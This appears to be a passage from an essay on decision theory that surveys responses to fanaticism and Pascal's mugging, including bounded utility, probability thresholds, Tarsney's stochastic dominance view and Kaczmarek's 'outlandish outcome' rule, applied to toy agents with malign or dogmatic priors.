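Opponents of fanaticism can keep both Separability and Reflection. One way is to assign our galaxy and a distant one separate bounded utilities and add them. What happens in the distant galaxy then never affects a choice about ours. The drawback is that, because each utility is bounded, no number of happy lives there can make up for a large enough loss here. Russell doesn't claim to know which view is right, and given his results, each side seems to have to give up a principle it would have liked to keep.

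### Neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical

Someone can reject fanaticism without having to refuse long shots. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) separates the claim that we must accept such gambles from the claim that we must refuse them, and argues that the second can't be defended in its general form.

Real choices rarely involve raising the chance of success from zero to something tiny. A voter's candidate might already have a 50 per cent chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Someone who dislikes fanaticism will also want to prefer a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability in cases like this, however much is at stake.

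Suppose an agent always prefers saving one extra life for certain to a one-in-a-thousand shift in the probability of any larger gain. It starts with a plan that saves 1,001 lives whichever of 1,000 raffle tickets wins. We offer to save one more life whichever ticket wins if the agent gives up 1,001 lives on the first ticket, and it accepts. We then make the same offer for each of the other tickets, and it accepts every time. Every ticket has then gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001, so the plan saves 1,000 lives for certain. The agent preferred each new plan to the one before, but the final plan saves one fewer life than the original whichever ticket wins.

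Bounded utility never produces such a cycle, so it can't always favour the sure improvement. Improvements add very little utility near the upper bound. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, an agent with bounded utility may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain, because the life would most likely be added to a world already close to that bound.

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should accept that rational agents may leave some prospects unranked. One theory that allows this requires only that agents reject stochastically dominated options. It permits an agent to refuse the mugger, but also to pay. Without enough background uncertainty, it even permits someone to save one life for certain instead of taking a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million, since neither option dominates.

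### Refusing the mugger but not the long shot

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that muggings and fanaticism raise separate questions, although the debate usually treats muggings as a test of fanaticism. In one of his cases, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for your pocket change. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and will release it, for the same price, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Many people would refuse the man and pay the warlord, even though the expected values may be equal.

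A threshold for small probabilities can't distinguish the mugger's offer from a familiar long shot if the two are equally probable. Kaczmarek proposes that we may ignore an outcome if it is outlandish, meaning that it could happen only on models of the world to which we give very little credence in total. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our best understanding of the weather, whereas magic would force us to abandon our understanding of physics. On this proposal, a fanatic can refuse the mugger and still accept familiar long shots.

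The rule must refer to credence. An earlier version measured only how far an outcome departs from our best model. Suppose two theories of physics are equally plausible, and on one of them a machine in your garage would destroy the world. The average departure might be large enough for the earlier rule to ignore that outcome, even though switching on the machine would be mad. Combining the models' credence also avoids the partition problem, at least if we can say which models belong together.

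The rule's verdict on Dyson's Wager is less clear. Positronium computers involve physics rather than magic, but they depend on a structure that the universe probably lacks. Whether we may ignore them depends on how low our credence in a model must be for us to scarcely believe it, and the rule sets no threshold. Any fault in the agent's prior also carries over to the rule. In the invented figures for the malign prior argument, the simulators' hypothesis had 2^50 times the weight of ordinary physics, so an agent with those beliefs would find ordinary physics outlandish.

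### What happens when the strange hypothesis is probable

A ceiling on utility doesn't stop the apple god with a prior of 0.02, because his reward of 1, against 0.01 for apples, is already on a bounded scale. Ignoring probabilities below one in a million doesn't exclude him either. A threshold of 3 per cent would, but the agent would then also ignore a 2 per cent risk of dying in an operation. Under Kaczmarek's rule, the agent could disregard him only if a probability of 2 per cent counted as scarcely believing in him.

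Ignoring small probabilities makes things worse when the prior is dogmatic. Suppose the prior favours the hell environment so strongly that the ordinary hypotheses, including the true one, have a total probability of about one in 10 million. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million would discard them and obey for any reward above zero. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would rebel if the reward for rebelling under the ordinary hypotheses were large enough.

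Bounded utility and thresholds therefore protect an agent only from low-probability, high-stakes hypotheses. The theory that forbids only stochastically dominated options also lets the agent resist other hypotheses. Eating apples gives a 98 per cent chance of at least 0.01, and abstaining gives a 2 per cent chance of 1, so neither dominates and the agent may eat. It may also depart from the policy favoured by the dogmatic prior, because following that policy guarantees a small reward while departing from it has a slight chance of a larger one.

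This freedom depends on what else the agent cares about. If it also values distant events, and its uncertainty about them has a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10 units or more, abstaining dominates and the apple god again controls its choice. An agent like AIXI, which cares only about its own rewards, has no such background uncertainty, so the theory permits it to test the god or the hell but also to obey them forever.
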